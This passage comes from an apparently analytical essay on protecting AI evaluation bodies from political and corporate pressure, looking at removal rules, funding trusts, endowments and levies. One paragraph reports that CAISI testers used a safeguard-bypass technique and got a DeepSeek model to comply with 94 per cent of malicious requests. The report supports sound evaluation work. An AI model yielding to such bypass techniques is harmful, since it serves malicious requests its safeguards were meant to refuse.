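A legislature can also let ministers overrule a body but make them do it in public. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. It must put the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. This discourages casual interference but doesn't cover private telephone calls. A legislature could require a testing body's leaders to disclose such calls publicly as well, though a leader whom the minister can dismiss at will would hesitate to do so.

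### The PCAOB after 2010

The PCAOB began with most of these protections. Its members served staggered five-year terms, and the SEC could remove them only for good cause. In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this restriction on removal violated the separation of powers. According to SCOTUSblog's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the problem was that the president could remove the SEC's own commissioners only for good cause too. A president who wanted to remove a board member had to persuade the commissioners, and could not dismiss them merely for refusing.

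The court struck out the board members' protection from removal and kept the rest of the Act. *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the removal limits were central to the Act, which had no clause preserving the rest without them. The PCAOB (2010) said it welcomed the chance to continue its work without interruption. It kept its powers over auditors, but its members could now lose their jobs whenever control of the SEC changed.

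SEC chairs from both parties have used this opening to replace members of the audit board. According to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*, Jay Clayton, chair during Trump's first presidency, used expired terms to appoint five new members in 2017. Gary Gensler, his successor under President Biden, fired the board's chair in 2021.

Erica Williams, who had led the board since 2022 and had angered audit firms with tougher oversight, left in July 2025. Bloomberg Law reported that the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, had asked her to go, and called her departure the third swing in the board's leadership and priorities since 2017. Atkins said he had accepted her resignation, but a source cited in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Ousts Erica Williams as PCAOB Chair* said he had asked for it first. The SEC named George Botic, a serving board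 member, as acting chair. Two days later, Atkins announced a search for five new members, according to PLI's *Change Underway at the PCAOB*.

On 22 January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a budget for the board that was 9.4 per cent smaller than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent. Eight days later it announced four appointments and kept Botic on as an ordinary member (SEC, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects. He retired in 2019, so the five-year bar did not apply to him. When the SEC chose them, Mark Calabria was an associate director of the White House budget office and Kyle Hauptman chaired the federal regulator of credit unions. Hauptman did not take his oath until 10 August (Hagy, 2026).

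The new leadership has started to change the board's work. In June, Logothetis set out plans to revamp the inspection programme and a new quality control standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By late August, the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

None of this proves capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which would require evidence that audit firms brought about the changes. The SEC used its lawful powers, and the new inspections might turn out better than the old ones. But the episode does show that staggered terms do little to protect a board whose members can be dismissed, since the Act's timetable opens about one seat a year and the SEC filled four at once.

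### The 2026 ruling on independent agencies

After 2010, Congress could still protect the heads of many agencies from removal under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

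The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who exercise this power do so on the president's behalf, and that they answer to the president only if the president can remove them. The majority had no doubt that the FTC exercises executive power, because the agency issues binding rules, investigates companies and sues them.

The decision settles only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. If the SEC is one of them, a president could replace its commissioners, and the new commissioners could then replace the PCAOB's members. The president would still need a majority on the SEC, which could take time, but this requirement would no longer give the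 PCAOB much protection.

The majority left some exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove for an alleged fault, could stay in office during her lawsuit. Accounts differ on how much this protects her. The Congressional Research Service describes the ruling as upholding the governors' removal protections. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, describes it as a decision to keep an injunction in place while courts examine the facts. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes it as a narrow ruling based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Even the narrow reading suggests that a charter with a for-cause removal rule should also include a right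 to answer the accusation before dismissal.

The other exception matters more for AI. A body that exercises no executive power may still be allowed leaders whom the president cannot dismiss. The court declined to say where executive power ends, but it said that an agency exercises it when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. An AI board that could demand models from developers and fine those that refused would almost certainly be exercising executive power, but one that tested only the models developers chose to lend it, and then published the results, might not be. American drafters may therefore have to choose between giving a board power over companies and protecting its leaders from dismissal by the president.

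The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also use Senate confirmation, quorums (a minimum number of members who must be present before a board can act) and supermajority votes. But a quorum lets senators stop a board from acting by refusing to confirm new members, so it doesn't protect an evaluator from opponents who want it to stop. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 after Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox.

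Supermajority votes look more promising if Congress requires them only for certain decisions. On a board split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule means that at least one minority member must agree. The rule should require four votes even when seats are empty, since a president could otherwise dismiss the two minority members and let the other three decide alone. An AI board could require four votes to withhold a report or drop a test, but only a simple majority to start a test. Vacancies would then make it harder to withhold a report, although a president who emptied enough seats could still stop the testing.

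### The changes of mandate in 2025

UK AISI and CAISI had none of these protections when their governments changed their mandates in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name on 14 February. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

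Kyle called this the logical next step and said that the institute's work would not change. He was mostly right. The institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It also kept studying how well chatbots persuade people on political questions, which is not closely related to weapons or fraud. But the government had openly ruled out work on bias, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected.

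In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the US AI Safety Institute's research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". A researcher at one partner organisation complained anonymously that discriminatory systems might now go unchecked. On 3 June the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would test for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, examine foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that he considered burdensome.

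The US institute, CAISI, has continued to test AI models, so the claim by some critics that the government dismantled it is not literally true. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When its testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. That month OpenAI also said that it had fixed security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent.

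The choice of what to publish is more worrying. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on new or unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 CAISI's model reports covered Chinese systems, while its findings about American products reached the public mainly through the developers. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may have been sound, and security concerns about DeepSeek are reasonable. But the Commerce Department also promotes American AI, so it had more reason to welcome this report than a similar one about an American company. A change in which findings the government publicises fits the evidence better than a loss of technical ability does.

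### Companies and states at the UN panel

Protecting a research body from ministers does not stop companies from influencing it, and a dispute at the United Nations shows how the two aims can conflict. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on AI's risks and benefits. Its forty experts, who do not test models themselves, first met in March 2026.

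Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He describes the bargaining over the UN's AI panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative and governance guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Shielding the panel from large technology companies had wide support, but four of the forty experts work mainly for such companies in the United States.

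Part of the explanation may be that the AI panel has no assembly of all member states. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), such an assembly decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI panel's founding resolution also did not set out a process for making the rules, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write them. Keeping governments at a distance therefore also removed the outsiders who could have imposed strict rules on company ties. The IPCC has the opposite problem, because governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

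Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown in its first report that it was independent of either side. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

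They want to limit pressure from companies through published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts, and rules on when members must step aside. To limit pressure from states, they want to replace earmarked national donations with pooled funding and put a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The secretariat sits in the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to put the secretariat there.

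Government and company influence require separate safeguards. A declaration of shareholdings does not reveal that a government backed someone for loyalty, and a company employee can still shape a chapter when several states pool the funding. In a national testing body, a rule allowing dismissal only for cause would protect a scientist from the minister, but it would also protect one who had grown too close to a developer, so the charter would need to list undisclosed company interests among the causes for dismissal.

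### The "Who Can Say No?" term sheet

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) contains a term sheet for a body intended to be independent of both companies and governments. It would judge what AI developers disclose about their own decisions. Developers and others would answer publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A valid answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. The body would publish verdicts on these answers, but would not test models or certify that they are safe.

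The term sheet measures independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays that member. Its main provisions are:

- Five to seven named members, drawn from fields such as AI safety research, public health, institutional investment and law, choose their own chair. No laboratory or fund under judgement gets a seat.
- Members serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members can remove one.
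- Participating laboratories and investors pay into a common pool, which also pays the members. No contributor may supply more than 20 per cent, and two years of money must be in place before the first judgement.
- The organisation under judgement sees the verdict first, and its reply appears unchanged beside it. No other funder sees a verdict early.
- The body dissolves after two years if no laboratory or fund has taken part.

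Neither a minister nor a developer could dismiss a member under these terms, which is stronger protection than the PCAOB's members have. However, the term sheet does not say who appoints the first members, who fills vacancies, or whether members may serve again. The power to appoint members can harm independence as much as the power to remove them, because if the first contributors chose the members, they could pick lenient ones and never need to remove anybody.

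Removal by colleagues is also risky on a small board. If a majority of the other members can remove someone, three allies on a five-member board could vote out a fourth member and then the fifth. Requiring the board to show cause before an outside tribunal would protect dissenters better.

The cap on contributions means that at least five contributors must pay, and if there are exactly five, each supplies 20 per cent. If one leaves and the others keep paying the same amount, each then supplies 25 per cent, which breaks the cap. The body would therefore need many contributors to survive a protest withdrawal. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the payment a levy, but only participants pay it, so a laboratory can avoid it by not participating.

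Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind it recommends, and they disclose this interest. The paper presents the body as a second step, after laboratories have begun publishing answers on their own. The removal rule is probably the most useful part of the proposal for a testing body, though it should be combined with an appointment process, which the term sheet lacks.

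### The objection from democratic control

Some people think protecting leaders this way is wrong in principle. If an AI body studies the wrong risks or treats a company unfairly, voters need a way to correct it, and they cannot vote out a board that no elected official can dismiss. Chief Justice Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in *Slaughter*, arguing that officials answer to the president because the president can remove them, and the president answers to the people. The majority added that freedom from the president often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress.

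Protected leaders can also fail by doing too little. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A testing body could be just as timid, and a rule allowing removal only for cause would make its leaders hard to replace.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* offers one reply to the claim that protected bodies escape democracy altogether. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes her as saying that the ruling turns a duty to execute the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them. Congress is elected too, and it had decided that commissioners should keep their posts unless they did something wrong. Even if a president cannot redirect a body by dismissing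 its leaders, the legislature can still rewrite its statute. This is a good reply, but it is weaker in practice because legislatures act slowly and a president can veto changes to the statute.

A second reply is that dismissal is only one form of accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition under which a body is accountable if others can observe what it does, a competent forum can make it justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. Published reports and legislative hearings would meet the first two conditions. To meet the third, a charter could let the legislature remove leaders who persistently neglect the body's mandate and let courts overturn the body's orders. Rost also asks whether people affected by a decision can challenge it. For a testing body, that would mean giving developers a right of appeal.

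How much accountability a body needs depends on its powers. A body that only tests and publishes cannot force anyone to act, and a government that disagrees with its report can say so and ignore it. The democratic objection is much stronger against a board that could halt the release of a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it applies to the supervisors they propose, who could stop certain actions inside a laboratory, and call for time limits on stops and a fast right of appeal.

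Control by an elected executive is not always very democratic either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and reversed the suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process. A protected evaluator could not have prevented the suspension, but it could have published its own assessment of the models while the directive was in force.

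Britain has more freedom to experiment than the United States because no ruling like *Slaughter* stops Parliament from protecting the leaders of a body with real powers over companies. A later Parliament could remove that protection by passing another Act, but the government would have to defend the change in both Houses.

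## Where the money comes from

A government that cannot dismiss a testing body's leaders can still cut its budget, and a company that pays for testing can stop paying. The damage depends on who can withhold the money and how soon the body would run short. A body with two years of income in reserve can publish an unwelcome report and look for another funder, which is much harder for one that depends on a department's funding decision every year.

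### Annual appropriations

Taxpayers fund both UK AISI and CAISI. A September 2026 opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, put the British institute's government funding at £240 million in 2025 and its annual budget at about £66 million. The two figures look inconsistent.

Official plans from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated the AI Security Institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and a further £240 million over the following four years, at £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the £240 million came from the department's Spending Review settlement, the multi-year budget it agrees with the Treasury. The institute's website lists its funding as £66 million per financial year, which matches the department's plans only for 2025/26. The institute also has priority access to public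 computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion, so the cash figure understates what the state provides.

The 2025 plan therefore cut funding by 9 per cent and then froze it. If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices. DSIT said the money was enough to maintain current operations. Over the same period it planned to raise ARIA's allocation from £184 million to £400 million a year, so the freeze reflected DSIT's priorities as well as a shortage of money.

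The government changed course in October 2026, when the Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget a few days later included the money, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money must cover, although it specified three years for a smaller grant to the AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million is spread evenly over the three full financial years left in the plan, the institute's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

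*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, linked the pledge to the security incidents during AI testing that year. techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, had also requested more money for the institute in its Budget submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Such support is welcome, but a body that owes its budget partly to recent incidents and industry lobbying could lose the money if concern about the incidents fades or industry withdraws its support.

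DSIT could cut the institute's funding without a separate vote in Parliament, because Parliament approves the department's spending as a whole. DSIT says its published allocations are only a guide. It may move money between years, reallocate a programme's unspent money, and give lower priority to investments it thinks are not delivering. These powers are sensible for managing a £58.5 billion research budget, but they also mean officials could reduce the institute's funding mid-year and describe the decision as portfolio management.

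CAISI's budget is still usually given as $10 million a year, the Federation of American Scientists' figure for mid-2025. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) gives the same number for the US AI Safety Institute, citing a 2024 announcement by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Commentators have repeated this round number for more than two years, so it is a better guide to the centre's scale than to its present budget. Wallsten also lists £100 million as the British institute's annual budget, probably by treating the government's initial commitment as a yearly sum.

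Congress sets American appropriations each year and can cut them each time. If it misses the deadline, the affected agencies must suspend most of their work until it acts. At a centre as small as CAISI, moving a few specialists to other work would have much the same effect as a budget cut.

### Why a flat budget buys less each year

A testing body with a constant budget may still lose ground, because its tests wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of this process. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and in their model a system's score $s$ has three components:

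$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

Here $q$ is the system's true quality and $\xi$ is a systematic bias, which might come from questions leaking into the training data. The last term is random noise $\epsilon$ divided by the benchmark's validity $B$. As validity falls, this term grows and readers can learn less about the system from its score.

Validity falls because a question distinguishes between models only when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. Once every leading model answers it correctly, evaluators need harder questions, and few people can write questions that the best models get wrong but whose answers others can check. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, so each improvement in the models makes the next set of tests more expensive than the last.

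In the model, private producers would not fill the gap because they collect only a fraction, $\alpha$, of the benefit that good tests bring to regulators, customers and the public. A producer stops investing when the next improvement costs more than $\alpha$ times its value to society. If $\alpha$ is a quarter, the producer abandons every improvement that costs more than 25p for each £1 of public benefit.

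The argument for public money is sound within limits, but it assumes that the cost of testing accelerates. The paper reports higher pay for expert evaluation work among more than a thousand professionals on a commercial platform, which supports the claim that good evaluators are scarce. It does not show how quickly the cost of a test rises as models improve. AI systems might also help write and check the next generation of tests, which would lower the cost. Still, a frozen budget suits this field poorly because last year's tests may already be too easy.

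### Project grants

Many evaluators outside government rely on research grants and donated computing time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) argues that project funding can pay for a good evaluation but is poorly suited to sustaining a permanent team. When the project ends, so does the grant, and the evaluators disperse even though the developer keeps updating its model and new versions should be tested.

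Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects carried out between 2022 and 2025, coding who controlled each project's design and who controlled the resources it ran on. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to rent powerful chips for a study that needed about 20 hours of chip time. Lelapa AI in South Africa relied on free credits from Microsoft's cloud service. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, combined credits from five sources, each with its own application and expiry date.

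All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, according to Adan and colleagues. None had documented all three of dedicated computing power, a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the team and the mandate but no documented computing power of its own.

The study shows that competent people can complete an evaluation on short-term money and be left with no means to repeat it, which is a narrower claim than its proposition suggests. It has no comparison group of African teams with permanent funding, and it covers only visible projects, leaving out any whose work nobody documented. Two of the twelve projects never ran a model, and several others were academic studies whose teams may never have planned to continue them. One South African project received no outside funding and used university hardware and volunteers, yet Adan and colleagues rated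 its independence as high.

Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will, but they count a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. The distinction also matters in Britain, where the October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it does not have to judge the companies' products. But if UK AISI accepted credits on that scale, it would depend on two of the developers it tests for a resource that Parliament could not quickly replace.

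### Voluntary company money

Frontier developers have far more money than most philanthropists, and some already contribute to safety research. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from those companies and philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. This arrangement kept the companies out of decisions about individual grants but did not oblige them to contribute again.

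*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the forum build a larger fund on this model. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly data centres and chips. At the time, the companies considered spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. The paper compares this to what a large American company pays its auditors.

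Because the contribution is a percentage of investment, the fund would grow when companies built more, without anyone renegotiating the terms. But capital spending is an awkward measure of a developer's size. A company that owns its data centres would pay far more than a rival that trained an equally capable model on rented computers and so had little capital spending of its own. The drafters would need to count rental payments as well.

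A bigger problem is that any company could leave. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in the International Accord, an agreement on safety in clothing factories. Brands that sign pay for its staff and inspections on a sliding scale, which spreads the cost fairly among them, but a brand that refuses to sign pays nothing. An AI developer could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after one bad report.

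Funders can influence the work without explicitly threatening to leave. Wallsten argues that bodies dependent on the goodwill of the organisations they study drift towards consensus. His example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely financed. He credits it with useful products, including a public database of AI incidents, but says it does not produce work that makes funders uncomfortable. This is his judgement of one organisation, and he does not compare its output with that of a similar body funded differently. Even so, the incentive he describes is hard to avoid when every contributor can leave.

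### The Oversight Board's trust

A donor can give up some of this power by putting money into an irrevocable trust, which prevents the donor from taking it back. Meta did this for the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust started with $130 million to cover six years. It holds the contracts with board members, so Meta does not employ them. Separate trustees, who serve fixed terms, must consent before anyone ends a member's contract.

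Wallsten gives the size of the trust as $280 million, which is compatible with the earlier figure because Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. Kalkar and colleagues note that Meta has added to the trust periodically. It is mildly encouraging that Meta has so far kept paying for a board that sometimes overrules it, but the board decides disputes about posts and cannot halt the release of a profitable product.

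The original $130 million works out at nearly $22 million a year over six years, which the trust could pay only by spending its capital. Paying out 4 per cent a year, to make the money last indefinitely, would have provided just $5.2 million annually. Meta therefore gave the board a larger budget for a limited time.

This protection is strongest at the start. In the first year, the board could have offended Meta and still had almost six years of money. By the fifth year, it would have had little more than a year's money left, and its managers would have known that only Meta was likely to provide more. Kalkar and colleagues describe the board as wholly reliant on Meta for the trust's continued funding. Meta cannot cut the budget quickly, but it can decline to renew it, and everyone involved knows in advance when renewal is due.

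A testing body could require each developer to pay its contribution three years in advance, so that money arriving in 2027 paid for work in 2030. If a developer withdrew after a critical report, its earlier payments would still fund three more years of testing. This arrangement would cost more at the start and would work best with several contributors, since three years is not long to replace a sole funder.

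### An endowment

An endowment is a fund large enough to pay for an organisation out of its investment returns. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed one in March 2026 for a new research institute on AI governance. He wants to raise $250 million, mostly from frontier developers and perhaps a foundation or two, for a trust that would provide about $12 million a year in perpetuity. Donors would get no seats on the board, no vetoes and no right to take the money back. Trustees would have staggered appointments, and the rules on conflicts of interest would be public.

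The institute would employ about fourteen resident scholars, plus visitors. It would study competition between developers, whether safety policies change what companies do, and how countries might verify an agreement. Wallsten deliberately excludes model testing, partly because an institute that needed access to models would again depend on the companies' goodwill. An endowment suits this plan because scholars cost much less than a permanent testing operation with its own computers.

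The capital an endowment needs equals the annual income it must provide divided by the share it pays out each year. If UK AISI needed £66 million a year and the payout was 4 per cent, the calculation would be:

$$\frac{£66\text{ million}}{0.04} = £1.65\text{ billion}$$

That is almost seven times the £240 million in the four-year plan. Even Wallsten's smaller proposal is a little optimistic by this standard, because it would pay out 4.8 per cent, or $12 million from $250 million. At 4 per cent, the trust would yield only $10 million, and it would need $300 million to yield $12 million. The trustees might be able to sustain the higher rate in good decades, but after a long fall in markets they would have to cut the budget or spend capital.

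Neither a minister nor a developer can cut the money once it is in the trust, but the period before that is more dangerous. Wallsten expects the institute to raise its endowment during its first two years, using its early research to persuade donors. It would therefore need to impress frontier developers while choosing its first scholars and questions. He acknowledges in general terms that founders' influence is strongest when an institution begins. It would be safer to secure the endowment before publishing anything about the donors. Wallsten prefers to prove that the work is good first, as the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, did in the 1980s. That makes sense for fundraising, but the Santa Fe founders were not asking for money from companies they planned to study.

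Money also doesn't protect researchers if their host controls whether they can use it. The Future of Humanity Institute, a group at Oxford that studied risks to human survival, had several million pounds of outside funding a year. According to Wallsten's inventory, its faculty froze fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023, and the university closed the institute in April 2024. Accounts differ on how far administrative friction or controversies around its director were to blame. Either way, an endowment held by the university would not have saved it, which is why Wallsten wants his institute to be a separate legal entity with its own board.

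For a testing body, the greatest drawback of an endowment is that its income will not rise as the work gets harder. If testing costs grew by 10 per cent a year in real terms, an endowment that only kept pace with prices would pay for about half as much testing after seven years. Another drawback is that a body with guaranteed money can more easily ignore outside reviews, unless its deed forces the trustees to act on them. Wallsten suggests such a review for his institute, which would change course or close if it had not informed any real decision within five years.

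### Fees for a service

Governments can make public testing less dependent on taxes and donations by requiring companies to help pay for it. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, American drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The agency decides whether the evidence is good enough, and paying the fee does not entitle a company to approval.

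The act expires unless Congress renews it, as it has done roughly every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it will finish reviews. An individual company has little power to withhold money, because it must apply for approval before it can sell a new drug. The industry as a whole has more influence, because it negotiates the goals for the reviews it pays for. Those talks could push the agency towards speed, even if no company ever asks for a lenient decision.

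Kalkar and colleagues take the drug fees as one model for AI. They argue that developers should pay for verification because they create the risks, profit from the products and know more about the dangers than anyone else. This is a good reason to charge developers, but the American drug fees work because the law makes review compulsory. UK AISI tests models that companies provide voluntarily. If it charged £2 million per test, a developer could avoid the fee by declining the test, and the institute would lose both the income and access to the model.

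A fee for each test also makes the body's income depend on how many tests it completes, so its managers might prefer ten quick evaluations to one year-long investigation. The legislature would do better to charge companies whether or not the body tested their models that year.

### A compulsory levy

Congress chose a levy to fund the PCAOB, which collects "accounting support fees" from public companies and from broker-dealers, firms that trade securities. A company that refuses to pay faces legal action. Since most of the money comes from the companies whose accounts are audited, the audit firms that the board inspects have little opportunity to reduce its funding by withholding payment.

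The legislature first sets or approves a budget $B$. It then picks a base, which is some measurable quantity $x$ for each company, and charges company $i$ its share of the total:

$$\text{fee}_i = B \times \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bases public companies' fees on their stock market value. Market value would be a poor choice for AI, because some frontier developers have been private companies and others earn most of their money from advertising or software unrelated to frontier models. Revenue, computing power and the number of models are more plausible bases, but they would lead to very different fees.

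Three imaginary developers must together provide £100 million. Company A is an established business with revenue of £30 billion, 40 per cent of the computing power used for training, and two models. Company B has revenue of £15 billion, also uses 40 per cent of the computing power, and has three models. Company C has revenue of £5 billion, uses 20 per cent of the computing power, and sells five specialised models.

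| Company | Fee by revenue | Fee by computing power | Fee by number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60 million | £40 million | £20 million |
| B | £30 million | £40 million | £30 million |
| C | £10 million | £20 million | £50 million |

Revenue is the easiest base to verify because companies already keep audited accounts, and it reflects their ability to pay. But a diversified company could keep disputing how much of its revenue came from AI, and a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it sold anything. A developer that gives its models away might pay almost nothing.

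Computing power is a closer measure of who is building the most capable systems. A rule based on it would cover a start-up with no sales, but officials would need reliable records from developers and cloud companies. They would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used to run models as well as to train them. Wallsten notes that more efficient algorithms are weakening the link between computing power and capability, so the rule would need frequent revision.

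Counting models is simple and seems to track the evaluators' workload, but it is the easiest base to manipulate. A company could combine five products under one name or call a new model an update. Counting models can also be very unfair to a small developer, as Company C's bill shows. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a more careful version that accounts for model families, significant changes, the access evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. That would match fees to costs more closely, but the body's officials would have to make judgements that companies could contest.

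It seems best to base the levy mainly on revenue from AI products, with a minimum fee for any company whose training runs exceed a stated amount of computing power. The minimum would cover developers with large models but small sales. Most frontier developers have their headquarters abroad, so a British levy would also need a rule for charging foreign companies. Parliament could charge them on their sales in Britain, but a company might then threaten to withdraw its products. That threat would be more credible from a start-up than from a company with large British customers.

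### When a large payer stops

The number of payers matters as much as the base. The PCAOB can spread its costs over thousands of companies, but frontier AI has only a few large developers. Suppose a testing body has a budget of £100 million and four companies pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of it. If the largest payer becomes insolvent, leaves the country or refuses to pay while it fights the levy in court, the body loses £40 million a year. A reserve of £50 million would cover the gap for 15 months.

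That might be long enough to recalculate the shares. The remaining three companies would then pay £50 million, £33.3 million and £16.7 million, an increase of two-thirds for each. They would surely complain about paying more because a competitor had not paid. The body would also be more exposed than before, because its largest payer would now provide half the budget and the reserve would be nearly empty.

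Drafters can work out the necessary reserve by multiplying the largest annual fee by the number of years it would take to replace it. If a lawsuit could delay payment for two years, this body would need £80 million. Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to require payment in advance, provide for enforcement, and set rules for insolvency and refilling the reserve. They also want a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, which neither funders nor the original evaluators could veto. Keeping this money separate from the reserve for unpaid fees would be wise, because a developer's default could otherwise use up the money for investigating that developer.

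Legislators could also reduce the risk by charging more companies. Kalkar and colleagues expect businesses that deploy AI to contribute as the system grows. Charging large business users would make the levy more like the PCAOB's, which comes mostly from companies that need trustworthy audits. But the case for charging these users is weaker, because they had no part in designing the models. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest here, because they are affiliated with a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and evaluators would gain from a large guaranteed fund.

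### Depending on the industry's prosperity

An overseer funded by charges on the industry could have a reason to want the industry to prosper. A critical report that led customers to abandon a large developer might seem to threaten the overseer's income. Staff might not think about this consciously, but managers planning next year's recruitment probably would.

The levy's formula determines whether the overseer's budget rises and falls with the industry's revenue. A levy set at 0.2 per cent of revenue would raise £100 million from an industry earning £50 billion, but only £50 million if revenue fell by half. Under the PCAOB's approach, officials approve the budget first and then divide it among the companies. If revenue fell by half, the budget would stay at £100 million and the rate would double to 0.4 per cent. If a critical report hurt only one company, its competitors would pay a larger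 share the next year and the overseer would lose no funding.

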